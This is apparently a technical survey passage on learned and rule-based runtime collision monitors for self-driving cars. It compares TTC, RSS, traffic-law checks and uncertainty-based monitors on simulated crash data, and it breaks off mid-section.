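# Learned runtime safety monitors for autonomous driving: predicting collisions, counting false alarms and searching for the monitor's own errors

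## What does a runtime safety monitor do in a self-driving car?

A runtime safety monitor is a component of a self-driving car that estimates whether a collision is coming while the car is on the road. It reads data from the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perceive the road, plan a path and steer without a human driver. The car that the ADS drives is called the ego vehicle. The monitor outputs a risk score, or an alert once the score passes a limit, but it does not control the car, so another part of the car has to respond.

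Developers add monitors because testing before release cannot cover every situation a car will meet. Much of a modern ADS consists of neural networks, which learn their behaviour from training data instead of following written rules. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, add that some accidents arise from the way parts interact, even when each part is reliable. A faulty part, meanwhile, does not always cause harm. In one of their examples, an ADS mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. A safety monitor therefore has to predict the outcome for the whole car instead of only counting one component's errors.

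Some monitors apply fixed rules to distances and speeds. One example is time-to-collision (TTC), the distance to another road user divided by the closing speed. Another is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses. Other monitors use recorded or simulated driving to learn what tends to precede a crash.

### The two designs of driving system

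The data a monitor can read depends on the design of the ADS. A modular system divides the work among separate programs that pass messages to one another. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Localization estimates where the ego vehicle is. Perception uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) to detect and track the road users around it. Prediction estimates where those road users will go. Planning then produces a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

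Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu, follows this pattern. The documentation of an early version describes the planned path as spatio-temporal, meaning that it specifies where the car should be and when. A monitor attached to such a system can read every message in the chain, and each message has a definite meaning. In principle, the monitor can detect a conflict between two modules, such as a planned path that crosses the space where the prediction module expects another car to be.

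An end-to-end system replaces the chain of modules with one learned model that maps sensor data to a planned path or to driving commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute its appeal to two weaknesses of the modular design. Developers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and information gets lost at each handover between modules. The narrowest end-to-end systems take in camera images and output steering commands. A monitor then has the images, the steering command and the network's internal activations, which are long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning.

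Most current end-to-end systems expose more than that. Guan and colleagues point out that many influential ones keep structured intermediate results, such as a bird's-eye view of the scene or a map of occupied space. By their definition, these systems are end-to-end because training tunes all the parts together towards the final driving behaviour.

Carmakers also combine the two designs. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end system with a classical safety stack running in parallel. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless cars, has added a separate AI-based safety system that checks every path its ADS proposes because, it says, pure end-to-end networks are opaque. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, similarly warned about competitors' growing reliance on such networks in Axios'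 *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the safety system it describes is a runtime monitor on a commercial fleet.

### Judging the risk and reacting to it

Engineers usually separate the component that assesses danger from the component that responds to it. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which began as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to neural networks. A high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the machine, and a much simpler safe controller can halt or steady it. The monitor switches to the safe controller when it detects danger and switches back once the danger has passed. Frequent switching can make a machine unstable, so designers may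 set a stricter condition for switching back than for switching to the safe controller.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while recovery is still possible. For a simple machine, engineers can calculate which states allow recovery, and Nesti and colleagues do this for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright. For their second machine, a small wheeled rover with a camera and lidar, they instead use a safety envelope, which can cap the speed or set a minimum distance from obstacles, because in complex cases it is hard to write equations that cover every unsafe situation. A car in traffic is more like the rover than the pendulum, since its chance of recovery depends partly on what other drivers do next. A learned monitor replaces the fixed envelope with a prediction.

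The safe controller can be far less capable than the system it replaces. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a single predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. For cars, Sharifi and colleagues mention an emergency stop or a switch to a less efficient but trustworthy component.

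A correct alert does not help if the car's response fails. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which presents a safety system for closed-loop driving (driving in which the system's actions change what happens next), describes a case in which animals crossed the road. A monitor with RSS rules detected the conflict and requested braking. The car compared scores for that request and its original plan, and chose the original plan because it scored higher. Later braking did not prevent the collisions. In another case, with a pedestrian in the lane, the same rules did prevent a collision. Both examples come from a paper that promotes a competing method, so they do not show how often braking requests are overruled. They do show that testing a monitor's predictions is not enough to establish whether it makes the car safer.

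### The prediction task

A learned monitor estimates the risk of a collision many times a second. Cheng and colleagues define this task on the recording of a drive, which consists of frames. Each frame is one time step with all the messages that the modules sent. At every frame, the monitor receives a window of the most recent frames and returns a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a higher estimated risk that the ego vehicle will collide within the next H seconds, where H is the prediction horizon.

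To train and test the monitor, researchers need the right answer for every frame, and they obtain it afterwards from the full recording. If the frame occurs at time t and the first collision at time T, the label y is

y(t) = 1 if 0 < T − t ≤ H, and y(t) = 0 otherwise.

A frame labeled 1 is unsafe. If a crash happens 20 seconds into a run and the horizon is 3 seconds, the frames from second 17 up to the moment before impact are unsafe, and all earlier frames are safe. In a run without a collision, every frame is safe. The simulator supplies the collision time used for labeling, but the monitor never receives it.

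This simple definition counts some reasonable alerts as errors. A near miss in which two cars pass within a hand's breadth of each other is labelled "safe", so an alert there is an error. An alert 3.5 seconds before a real crash is also an error because it falls outside the window, although a driver might find it useful. The label doesn't depend on fault, so a frame is unsafe even if another car causes the collision.

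Sharifi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by forecasting a continuous quantity. In their aircraft-taxiing example, this is the distance from the runway's centreline minus a limit of 5 metres. Their monitor forecasts the quantity for each time step up to the horizon, using its past values, the learned component's outputs and the operating conditions. If the highest forecast value reaches zero, the monitor predicts a violation. It also forecasts a range of likely values, so the developer can act on the pessimistic end. A near miss appears as a value just below zero, whereas a yes-or-no collision label would not show how close it was.

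### Counting hits and false alarms

A score becomes an alert through the alert threshold, the value above which the monitor raises the alarm. Suppose that a monitor processes 1,000 frames, of which 50 are unsafe, and that some threshold gives these invented counts:

| | Unsafe frames | Safe frames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| No alert | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

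Recall is the share of unsafe frames that the monitor flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe frames that it wrongly flags (38 of 950, or 4%). Precision is the share of alerts that are right (40 of 78, or about 51%). Almost half of the alerts are false even with an FPR of 4%, because safe frames far outnumber unsafe ones. The share of false alerts rises as collisions become rarer. Many papers also report the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 62.5% here.

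A lower threshold catches more unsafe frames but also flags more safe ones, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding FPR or precision. AUROC and average precision each summarise performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe frame scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so random scores give an AUROC of 50%. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall. It is more sensitive to how rare unsafe frames are, and random scores give an average precision roughly equal to the share of unsafe frames in the data, which is 5% in the example.

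Researchers can also score a monitor by whole drives. Cheng and colleagues count a collision as detected if the monitor flags at least K frames in a row, and they report results for K = 1 and K = 3. With K = 1, a single flagged frame anywhere in the run counts, even if it comes long before the danger. A monitor that raises alerts more or less at random can therefore look better than it is, so researchers also need to check the frame-level figures.

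### Logical and concrete scenarios

Waiting for real crashes would take too long and cost too much, so researchers generate dangerous situations in simulation. They describe these situations using terms from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018), which distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve". A logical scenario expresses this description as parameters with ranges, such as the lane width, the radius of the curve and the positions of the two vehicles. It can also include conditions, such as the truck being ahead of the car. A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter, and a simulator can run only scenarios at this level.

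A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, so the results depend on how the concrete scenarios are chosen. Menzel and colleagues allow a logical scenario to include the probability of each value in real traffic. Sampling with those probabilities produces mostly uneventful drives, while sampling evenly from the whole range produces unusual combinations as often as ordinary ones. With even sampling, the share of crashes in the data reflects the chosen ranges rather than how often crashes happen on the road.

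### The EvoEye test bed

Cheng and colleagues built their monitor, EvoEye, for Apollo and tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They kept Apollo's perception running on simulated sensor data, so Apollo can make perception errors, which pass into its plans and into the messages that the monitor reads. Several earlier studies of driving systems instead gave the ADS the true positions of all road users straight from the simulator, which rules out failures caused by perception errors.

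Both logical scenarios are based on a catalogue of pre-crash situations published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In the highway cut-in, the ego vehicle shares a multi-lane road with six other vehicles that overtake, cut in from adjacent lanes or brake suddenly in front of it. This scenario's 20 parameters set positions, speeds, the triggers for the cut-ins and the braking. In the unprotected intersection, the ego vehicle drives through a four-way crossing while five vehicles turn across its path, cross from the side or merge from a right turn. This scenario's 10 parameters set the speeds and start times of those five vehicles.

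The system records 20 frames a second, and the monitor reads five at a time, about a quarter of a second of driving. The horizon H is 3 seconds. Earlier work treats the period from 0.5 to 3 seconds before impact as useful for preventive action, and Cheng and colleagues chose the upper end to allow early warnings.

For each logical scenario, they spent 12 hours drawing concrete scenarios evenly from the parameter ranges. The first six hours supplied the training data. They divided the rest into a validation set and a test set three times as large. On the validation set, they chose one alert threshold for a target false positive rate of 1% and another for 5%. They then applied both thresholds unchanged to the test set, where the actual rate can differ from the target.

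| Logical scenario | Set | Scenarios run | With a collision | Frames | Unsafe frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway cut-in | Training | 107 | 36 | 43,128 | 1,778 (4.1%) |
| | Validation | 25 | 6 | 10,330 | 301 (2.9%) |
| | Test | 75 | 25 | 32,546 | 1,242 (3.8%) |
| Unprotected intersection | Training | 177 | 137 | 38,321 | 6,355 (16.6%) |
| | Validation | 45 | 35 | 9,639 | 1,637 (17.0%) |
| | Test | 132 | 99 | 29,783 | 4,551 (15.3%) |

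Apollo crashed in a third of the highway test runs and three quarters of the intersection runs. The scenarios were deliberately dangerous, so these rates do not show how often Apollo would crash on a public road. The frequent crashes are useful for training, because a monitor cannot learn what precedes a collision from data with hardly any collisions.

The comparison of monitors is an open-loop test, in which each monitor scores completed drives and no alert makes the car brake. The frame counts also overstate the amount of evidence, because consecutive frames are a twentieth of a second apart and nearly identical. All 1,242 unsafe frames in the highway test set come from 25 crashes, so missing one more crash lowers a monitor's recall by four percentage points when recall is counted by collision.

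## Which hazards do fixed safety rules miss?

A fixed rule is the obvious first choice for a runtime monitor because it doesn't have to learn from recorded crashes. An engineer writes down a condition on distances, speeds or signals, and the monitor raises an alert when the condition fails. The monitor misses any hazard the condition doesn't cover. TTC, the RSS following distance and traffic laws written in formal logic miss different hazards.

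### Time-to-collision

If the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a car 30 metres ahead drives at 15 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the time to collision (TTC) is 6 seconds. A TTC monitor raises an alert when the TTC falls below a limit, such as 3 seconds.

Time to collision (TTC) assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed and direction. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) treats TTC as the simplest of a family of forecasts. The others also use acceleration and further rates of change, estimated from the last few positions.

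When two cars drive at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision (TTC) is infinite, however small the gap. Suppose the ego vehicle follows 10 metres behind another car, both at 20 m/s, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². Half a second later, the gap is 9 metres and the closing speed is 4 m/s, so the TTC is 2.25 seconds. If the ego vehicle does not react, it will hit the front car in only 1.1 seconds, because the closing speed keeps growing.

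A car in the next lane causes a similar problem. While it drives alongside at 20 m/s, the two paths run parallel and the TTC is infinite. Suppose its driver then slows to 18 m/s and moves into the ego vehicle's lane, 5 metres ahead of it. A monitor that considers only cars in its own lane gives no warning until the other car counts as being in that lane, when the TTC suddenly drops from infinity to 2.5 seconds. A monitor whose TTC includes sideways motion would react earlier, once the car began to drift across, but it could not react before then, even if a slow lorry ahead of the other car made a lane change likely.

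Henzinger and colleagues measured how badly TTC's straight-line assumption fails on bends, using a simulated model racing car. The monitor had to predict whether the car would come within half a metre of the edge of the track. With controllers that steer towards the widest free space and a half-second horizon, TTC caught 80.8% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the safe ones. The team's own forecast, which uses more than velocity, caught 99.3% but wrongly flagged 5.4%. With controllers that follow a smooth planned path and a one-second horizon, TTC was worse on both measures. It caught 87.0% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 23.6% of the safe ones, while the team's forecast caught 99.1% and wrongly flagged 9.9%. The track had no other traffic, so the experiment does not measure how often TTC fails among other drivers.

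### The RSS following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They wanted an interpretable mathematical model of safety that people could check. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The car can check the condition from current positions and speeds. The proper response is a way of driving that avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition still holds.

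For a car that follows another in the same lane, the condition is that the gap exceeds

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f))

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car (the ego vehicle) and the front car,
- ρ is the longest time the rear car may take to start braking,
- a is the hardest it might accelerate during that time,
- b_r is the braking it then applies, which Hasuo takes to be the hardest comfortable braking, and
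- b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

For example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other, when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before braking, then needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

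The proof uses the worst case that the assumptions allow, in which the rear car accelerates for the whole response time while the front car brakes as hard as it can. Hasuo shows that the gap is then smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so only those two moments need checking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving machines, to repeat the proof for driving along a lane, and derives monitors from the same formal model.

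RSS covers the tailgating case that TTC misses. At 20 m/s, a 10-metre gap is far below the required 43 metres, so an RSS monitor raises an alert even when both cars are travelling at the same speed. It would also raise an alert at 40 metres, a two-second gap. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a defence of RSS from Mobileye's parent company Intel, Weast (2020) concedes that people often follow too closely to be sure of stopping if the car in front brakes with full force. In dense traffic, a monitor with these parameters would often raise alerts about driving that most people consider normal.

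The safe following distance formalizes only one of the five RSS principles. The others are to avoid cutting in recklessly, to treat right of way as given, not taken, to be cautious where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash when possible without causing another. Each traffic situation needs its own formulas and its own proof. For example, RSS has a sideways safe distance for the car in the next lane.

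### Traffic laws as formal specifications

A monitor can also check whether the car is about to break the law. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) does this for Apollo with Chinese traffic law. It expresses the laws in a language based on signal temporal logic, which combines conditions on measured quantities with time limits and terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Part of the article on red lights becomes a rule that, at all times, if the light is red, the stop line or junction is less than 2 metres away and the car is not turning right, its speed must fall below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds. The 2 metres and 3 seconds are choices made so that the vague legal text can be tested. Another rule, based on a different article, requires the fog lights and hazard lights to be on whenever the fog exceeds a set density.

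REDriver applies these formulas to Apollo's planned path and to the predicted movements of other road users and states of the traffic lights. It calculates a robustness value, which measures how far the plan is from a violation. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the planned top speed is 85 km/h, the value is 5. When several conditions must all hold, the robustness value is the lowest of their values. A value of zero or less counts as a violation. REDriver intervenes once the value falls below a chosen threshold, even if the plan is still legal, because the predictions may be wrong.

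In one worked example, the car approaches a junction where the light is about to turn red. Six seconds into the plan, the car would be 8.15 metres from the stop line and the robustness value would be 6.15, below the example's threshold of 10. REDriver finds the quantity in the plan for which a small change would raise this value most. In this case that quantity is the distance to the stop line, so REDriver moves the car's planned position at six seconds back by 7.7 metres and passes the altered plan to the control module. A separate check corrects commands that are not part of a planned path, such as switching on the lights.

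Sun and colleagues took simulated scenarios in which Apollo was known to break the law and replayed each one 100 times. At a double-lined junction, Apollo 7.0 complied with the traffic-light rules in 40 runs on its own and in up to 99 with REDriver. At a single-direction junction, the figures were 18 and 96. At a T-junction with heavy traffic, compliance rose only from 45 runs to 55, because Apollo's own stop command takes priority over the planned path. The average check took less than 2.5 milliseconds.

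The higher figures come from the best of 13 thresholds that Sun and colleagues compared on the same scenarios, so a threshold fixed in advance could do worse. At the single-direction junction, compliance fell to 35 runs or fewer with thresholds of 1.0 and above, because REDriver altered more than 40% of the plans, including many that needed no repair.

None of these figures is a count of collisions. At two of the three junctions, Apollo broke the rules by being too cautious and failing to drive on at a green light. Obeying the law can also be dangerous. Weast gives the example of a car that enters a junction on green, with the right of way, and crashes because another driver runs the red light.

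### Why a rule misses a hazard

Weast's junction is a hazard outside the specification, because the traffic-light rule works as written but does not mention the source of the danger. TTC likewise does not account for the car alongside. Hasuo regards such gaps as a central difficulty for RSS, because the number of driving situations is huge and even the simplest rule takes some effort to prove. Cheng and colleagues make a related point about interactions between several vehicles and failures that build up across the modules of an ADS, which a formula for a single pair of cars does not describe.

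A rule can also cover the hazard and still fail because perception supplies the wrong numbers. In the example above, suppose the front car is driving at 15 m/s but perception reports 20. The safe gap is 54 metres, but the monitor calculates 43 and accepts any gap above that. If perception misses the car altogether, the monitor has no gap to calculate. Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data throughout. Weast acknowledges that RSS depends on accurate positions and speeds, and proposes larger safety distances and two independent sets of sensors. A learned monitor that reads the same perception messages is exposed to the same errors.

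The remaining misses occur when the rules' assumptions are false. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap grows from 43 metres to 48, so a car that keeps 43 can hit it. Weast argues that the formulas should assume "reasonable and foreseeable" behaviour, not the worst that is physically possible. Otherwise every self-driving car would have to keep the distance it would need behind a racing car. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that this compromise is difficult because road conditions vary widely. Parameters that are safe on the worst surface leave a car little freedom on a good one, and the car cannot be certain which surface it is on.

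The sharpest dispute about assumptions is over hidden pedestrians. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) consider a car passing a row of parked vehicles from which a child could step out. Standard tests use a pedestrian moving at 5 km/h, but even young children can run twice that fast. A child one metre from the car's path reaches it in 0.72 seconds at 5 km/h and in 0.36 seconds at 10 km/h. A car with a response time of half a second would start braking before the slower child reached its path, but not before the faster one did.

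Graubohm and colleagues find the RSS documents contradictory on this point. The documents describe it as "too defensive" to slow down as if a person might emerge from every hidden space. Yet they clear a car of responsibility for hitting such a pedestrian only if it stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian becomes visible and its average speed from then until the impact is lower than the pedestrian's. According to Graubohm and colleagues, a car could meet the speed criterion only by driving slowly before anyone appears, perhaps at less than 10 km/h. They add that the documents do not disclose the assumptions behind the criteria or any estimate of the remaining risk.

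Even without worst-case assumptions, their own calculation gives much lower speeds beside parked cars than people drive today. They conclude that developers should not decide alone which assumptions are acceptable. Someone has to choose an assumed speed for the hidden child before a monitor can apply the rule. If that speed is walking pace, the monitor will accept an approach speed that is too high if the child runs.

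These causes need different remedies. A new rule can cover a situation the old rules left out, but it doesn't help when perception fails to detect a car. Stricter parameters catch more dangerous cases but also add alerts in ordinary traffic, much as lowering the alert threshold does with a learned monitor.

### TTC and RSS on Apollo's crashes

Cheng and colleagues ran TTC and RSS as monitors on the same Apollo recordings they used to test EvoEye. The table gives the single-frame results, with the alert threshold chosen for a 5% false-positive rate.

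| Logical scenario (unsafe frames) | Rule | Recall | Precision | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway cut-in (3.8%) | TTC | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 4.2% |
| | RSS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.9% | 5.3% |
| Unprotected intersection (15.3%) | TTC | 35.0% | 51.3% | 85.7% | 46.1% |
| | RSS | 2.0% | 40.5% | 50.6% | 16.2% |

On the highway, TTC and RSS both missed every unsafe frame. At the intersection, TTC was useful. It flagged about a third of the unsafe frames, and half of its alerts were correct. RSS was hardly better than chance there, with an AUROC near 50%. When the target fell to 1%, TTC's recall dropped to 8.9%.

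It is hard to judge the rules themselves from these figures, because Cheng and colleagues do not describe how they implemented the rules. They cite the original publications but give no formula, parameter values or list of inputs. It is unclear whether "RSS" here means only the following distance or also the rules for sideways distance and right of way, and whether the rules used the positions that Apollo perceived or the true ones from the simulator.

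RSS has the same precision and recall at the 5% and 1% false-alarm targets. At the intersection, these values correspond to wrongly flagging only about 0.5% of the safe frames, a tenth of what the 5% target allowed. The most likely explanation is that the implementation produced very few distinct scores, perhaps only "safe" and "unsafe", so no threshold could increase detections by allowing more false alarms. RSS can also produce graded scores. Hasuo describes a version in which the score is the margin by which the car satisfies or breaks the condition.

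The zeros on the highway are also surprising. Just before the ego vehicle runs into a car ahead, the gap approaches zero while the closing speed stays positive, so a TTC calculated from correct positions must become very short and the RSS condition must fail. Yet TTC raised no alert in any of the 25 highway runs that ended in a crash. The other car may usually have come from the side or from behind, perception may have reported wrong positions, or the thresholds may have made an alert almost impossible. Cheng and colleagues do not break the crashes down by type, so the data don't show which explanation is right. Apollo's messages did contain some warning, since the learned monitor flagged 48.9% of the same unsafe frames before its later rounds of training.

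The choice of crashes also puts the rules at a disadvantage. The test set contains only collisions that Apollo failed to avoid. If Apollo's planner already keeps a sensible distance from the car in front, simple rear-end crashes will be rare in the recordings, and the remaining crashes will be those that a distance rule handles badly. A monitor for Apollo has to catch those crashes, so the comparison is still relevant, but the same rules might do better on a weaker driving system.

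Two logical scenarios are enough to establish that a rule can fail and that its performance depends heavily on the situation, as the jump in TTC's recall from 0% to 35% shows. They cannot be used to estimate how often TTC or RSS would miss a hazard in everyday traffic, because they contain no pedestrians and their parameter ranges determine how often each kind of conflict occurs.

### The case for fixed rules

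Defenders of RSS have a more basic objection to this kind of test, which is that RSS defines proper conduct and does not forecast crashes. A gap below 43 metres means only that the car might be unable to stop in time if the one in front braked hard at that moment. Usually the front car does not brake, there is no collision, and the frame is labelled "safe". Even a perfect RSS monitor would therefore have low precision.

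Recall has a similar problem. Hasuo uses the example of a car with other vehicles on every side. If one of them steers into it, the car can't avoid the collision and, under RSS, isn't responsible for it. The EvoEye label doesn't take fault into account, so an RSS monitor that raises no alarm has missed a crash, even though its assessment of the ego vehicle's conduct was correct. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively.

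The purpose of RSS also limits what compliance can prove. Graubohm and colleagues observe that RSS primarily aims to exclude responsibility, not to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Passengers want to be warned of a crash whoever is to blame, and RSS may not settle the blame in every case. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes a rival measure of responsibility and objects that RSS gives awkward answers when a car helps other road users by departing from the proper response.

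Rules have practical advantages however that argument is settled. Anyone can read the 43-metre calculation, dispute the 4 m/s² and work out what a different value would do. A learned monitor has thousands of parameters with no comparable physical meaning. Rules also don't require crash data, which matters for a new vehicle or a new city. Weast adds that proving safety from driving records alone would take tens of billions of miles.

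Rules can also come with a guarantee. Hasuo proves that a car has no collision if, at every moment, either the condition of some RSS rule holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the matching condition held. The proof requires other road users to stay within the assumed limits and the rules to cover every moment of the drive. Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents, because human drivers will not always comply.

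An incomplete set of rules is still useful in the Simplex architecture. The RSS conditions determine when to switch from the ADS to a safe controller, which carries out the proper responses. The ADS can remain a black box because the guarantee depends only on the switch and the safe controller. Where no rule applies, the ADS continues to drive as well as it can. Each new rule covers more situations, and its proof still holds after the ADS software is updated. A developer could add a learned monitor for the situations that no rule covers, although its alerts would come without a proof.

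In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) adapt RSS to cars that send part of their computation to a remote computer over a wireless link. The link makes the response time longer and less predictable. In the example with both cars at 20 m/s, increasing the response time from 0.5 to 1 second increases the safe gap from 43 to 63 metres. Dehler and colleagues therefore let the car use the remote computer only while the traffic situation remains safe at the longer response time, and they report better safety than existing methods. Their version of RSS sets the response time according to where the computation runs, instead of assuming one fixed value.

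*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives RSS a smaller role, as an additional check on whether the car under test should have avoided a simulated crash. It replays the other vehicle's movements unchanged and substitutes a reference driver for the tested car. The main reference driver is a fuzzy safety model, which brakes harder as the danger grows. It uses graded braking because this resembles human driving more closely than a switch between safe and unsafe does. A graded danger score would also suit a runtime monitor, because the developer could choose the alert threshold.

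## Can unusual inputs or an uncertain model warn of a crash?

Developers train some learned monitors only on recordings of normal driving. These monitors raise an alert when a scene is unlike those recordings or when the driving network's output looks unreliable. Developers do not have to list hazards in advance, as they would for a fixed rule, or collect examples of collisions. The approach assumes that a driving network fails mainly in conditions its training data did not cover.

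Most research on these monitors concerns lane keeping in a simple simulator from the online school Udacity. A neural network takes the image from a front camera and outputs a steering angle. A failure usually means the car leaves the road.

### Reconstructing the camera image

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, presented SelfOracle, which later studies have used as their baseline. Its main part is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on normal driving, it rebuilds such images well. It has had no practice with snow or darkness, so it should rebuild those images badly. The reconstruction error e is the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′:

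e = (1/N) · Σ (x_i − x′_i)²

where N is the number of colour values in the image.

Setting the alert threshold does not require any crashes either. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is set so that, under the fitted curve, an error exceeds it with probability ε. In one example, the fitted curve has a mean error of 0.038, and ε = 1% gives a threshold of about 0.065. During a drive, SelfOracle compares the average error over the last few images with the threshold, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alert.

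Stocco and Calzana trained three driving networks that could complete several laps of three tracks in sunshine without failing. They then ran 72 simulations, 63 of them in conditions new to the networks: darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these. An alert counted as a success only if it fell within a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

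With ε set to 5%, the best-performing autoencoder caught 77% of the failures, and 28% of its alerts were correct. It wrongly flagged 4.6% of the windows in normal driving and 11.9% of the safe windows in changed weather. With ε at 1%, it caught 56% of the failures and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the windows in normal driving. The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1%, but that combination does not appear in the detailed results. At the 5% setting, an autoencoder with a single hidden layer caught 72% of the failures, while a convolutional one, a type designed for images, caught less than 4%.

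SelfOracle's performance declined only slightly when the alert had to come six seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result, because the bad weather on their tracks built up gradually by design. A monitor that detects thick fog gives an early warning of every crash in the fog, even if its score is unrelated to the crash itself.

### Measuring uncertainty inside the driving network

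SelfOracle uses only the camera image, so it can miss a fault in the driving network. ThirdEye, a monitor from 2022, instead uses attention maps, which are heat maps showing the parts of the image that most influenced the network's output. ThirdEye reduces each map to one score, such as the map's average value or an autoencoder's error in rebuilding it, and raises an alert when the score is far above its level in normal driving.

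Two other methods obtain several answers to the same image and measure how much they differ. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested both as crash predictors. Monte Carlo dropout runs the image through one network many times and switches off a different random set of neurons each time. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to stop a network from memorizing its examples. A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting values.

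In both cases, the spread of the answers is the risk score. Suppose five networks return steering angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees. The standard deviation is less than 0.1 degrees. If they return −5, 0, 2, 4 and 9 degrees, the mean is still 2 degrees, but the standard deviation is 4.6 degrees.

Grewal and colleagues used recordings of 265 failures by NVIDIA's steering network DAVE-2. Some failures occurred in extreme weather or darkness and some in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest occurred in sunshine, with versions of DAVE-2 that earlier researchers had deliberately given faults, such as poor training data. The table shows precision and then recall, averaged over alerts one, two and three seconds before the failure.

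| Monitor | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 72% / 95% | 44% / 84% | 65% / 57% | 60% / 79% |
| ThirdEye | 19% / 94% | 12% / 75% | 43% / 95% | 24% / 88% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 22% / 96% | 26% / 83% | 63% / 95% | 37% / 92% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 42% / 100% | 91% / 89% | 100% / 92% | 78% / 94% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% / 100% | 91% / 90% | 98% / 93% | 96% / 94% |

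SelfOracle missed more than 40% of the failures caused by faulty networks, probably because the sunny images looked much like its training data. ThirdEye caught nearly all of them, but more than half of its alerts were false. It also took about 100 times as long per image as an ensemble of five networks, which needed 2.5 milliseconds.

In extreme weather, more than half of the five-network ensemble's alerts were false, although the paper's abstract says ensembles detect most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks. The figures for every monitor are also best cases, because Grewal and colleagues chose each one's threshold setting by its results on these same failures. It is also unclear which laps the false alarm count covers, because the paper first describes counting false alarms in normal sunny laps and later describes measuring precision in abnormal conditions.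 If the count covered only sunny laps, the table does not show how often the monitors raised alerts during safe driving in the rain.

### Comparing the answers to altered images

*MarMot* takes a different approach to the same problem. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, use metamorphic relations, which are rules about how a system's output should change when its input changes in a known way. If a developer mirrors a camera image, a lane-keeping network should steer by the same angle in the opposite direction. For a steering angle s on the original image and s′ on the mirrored one, the score is

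u = |−s − s′|

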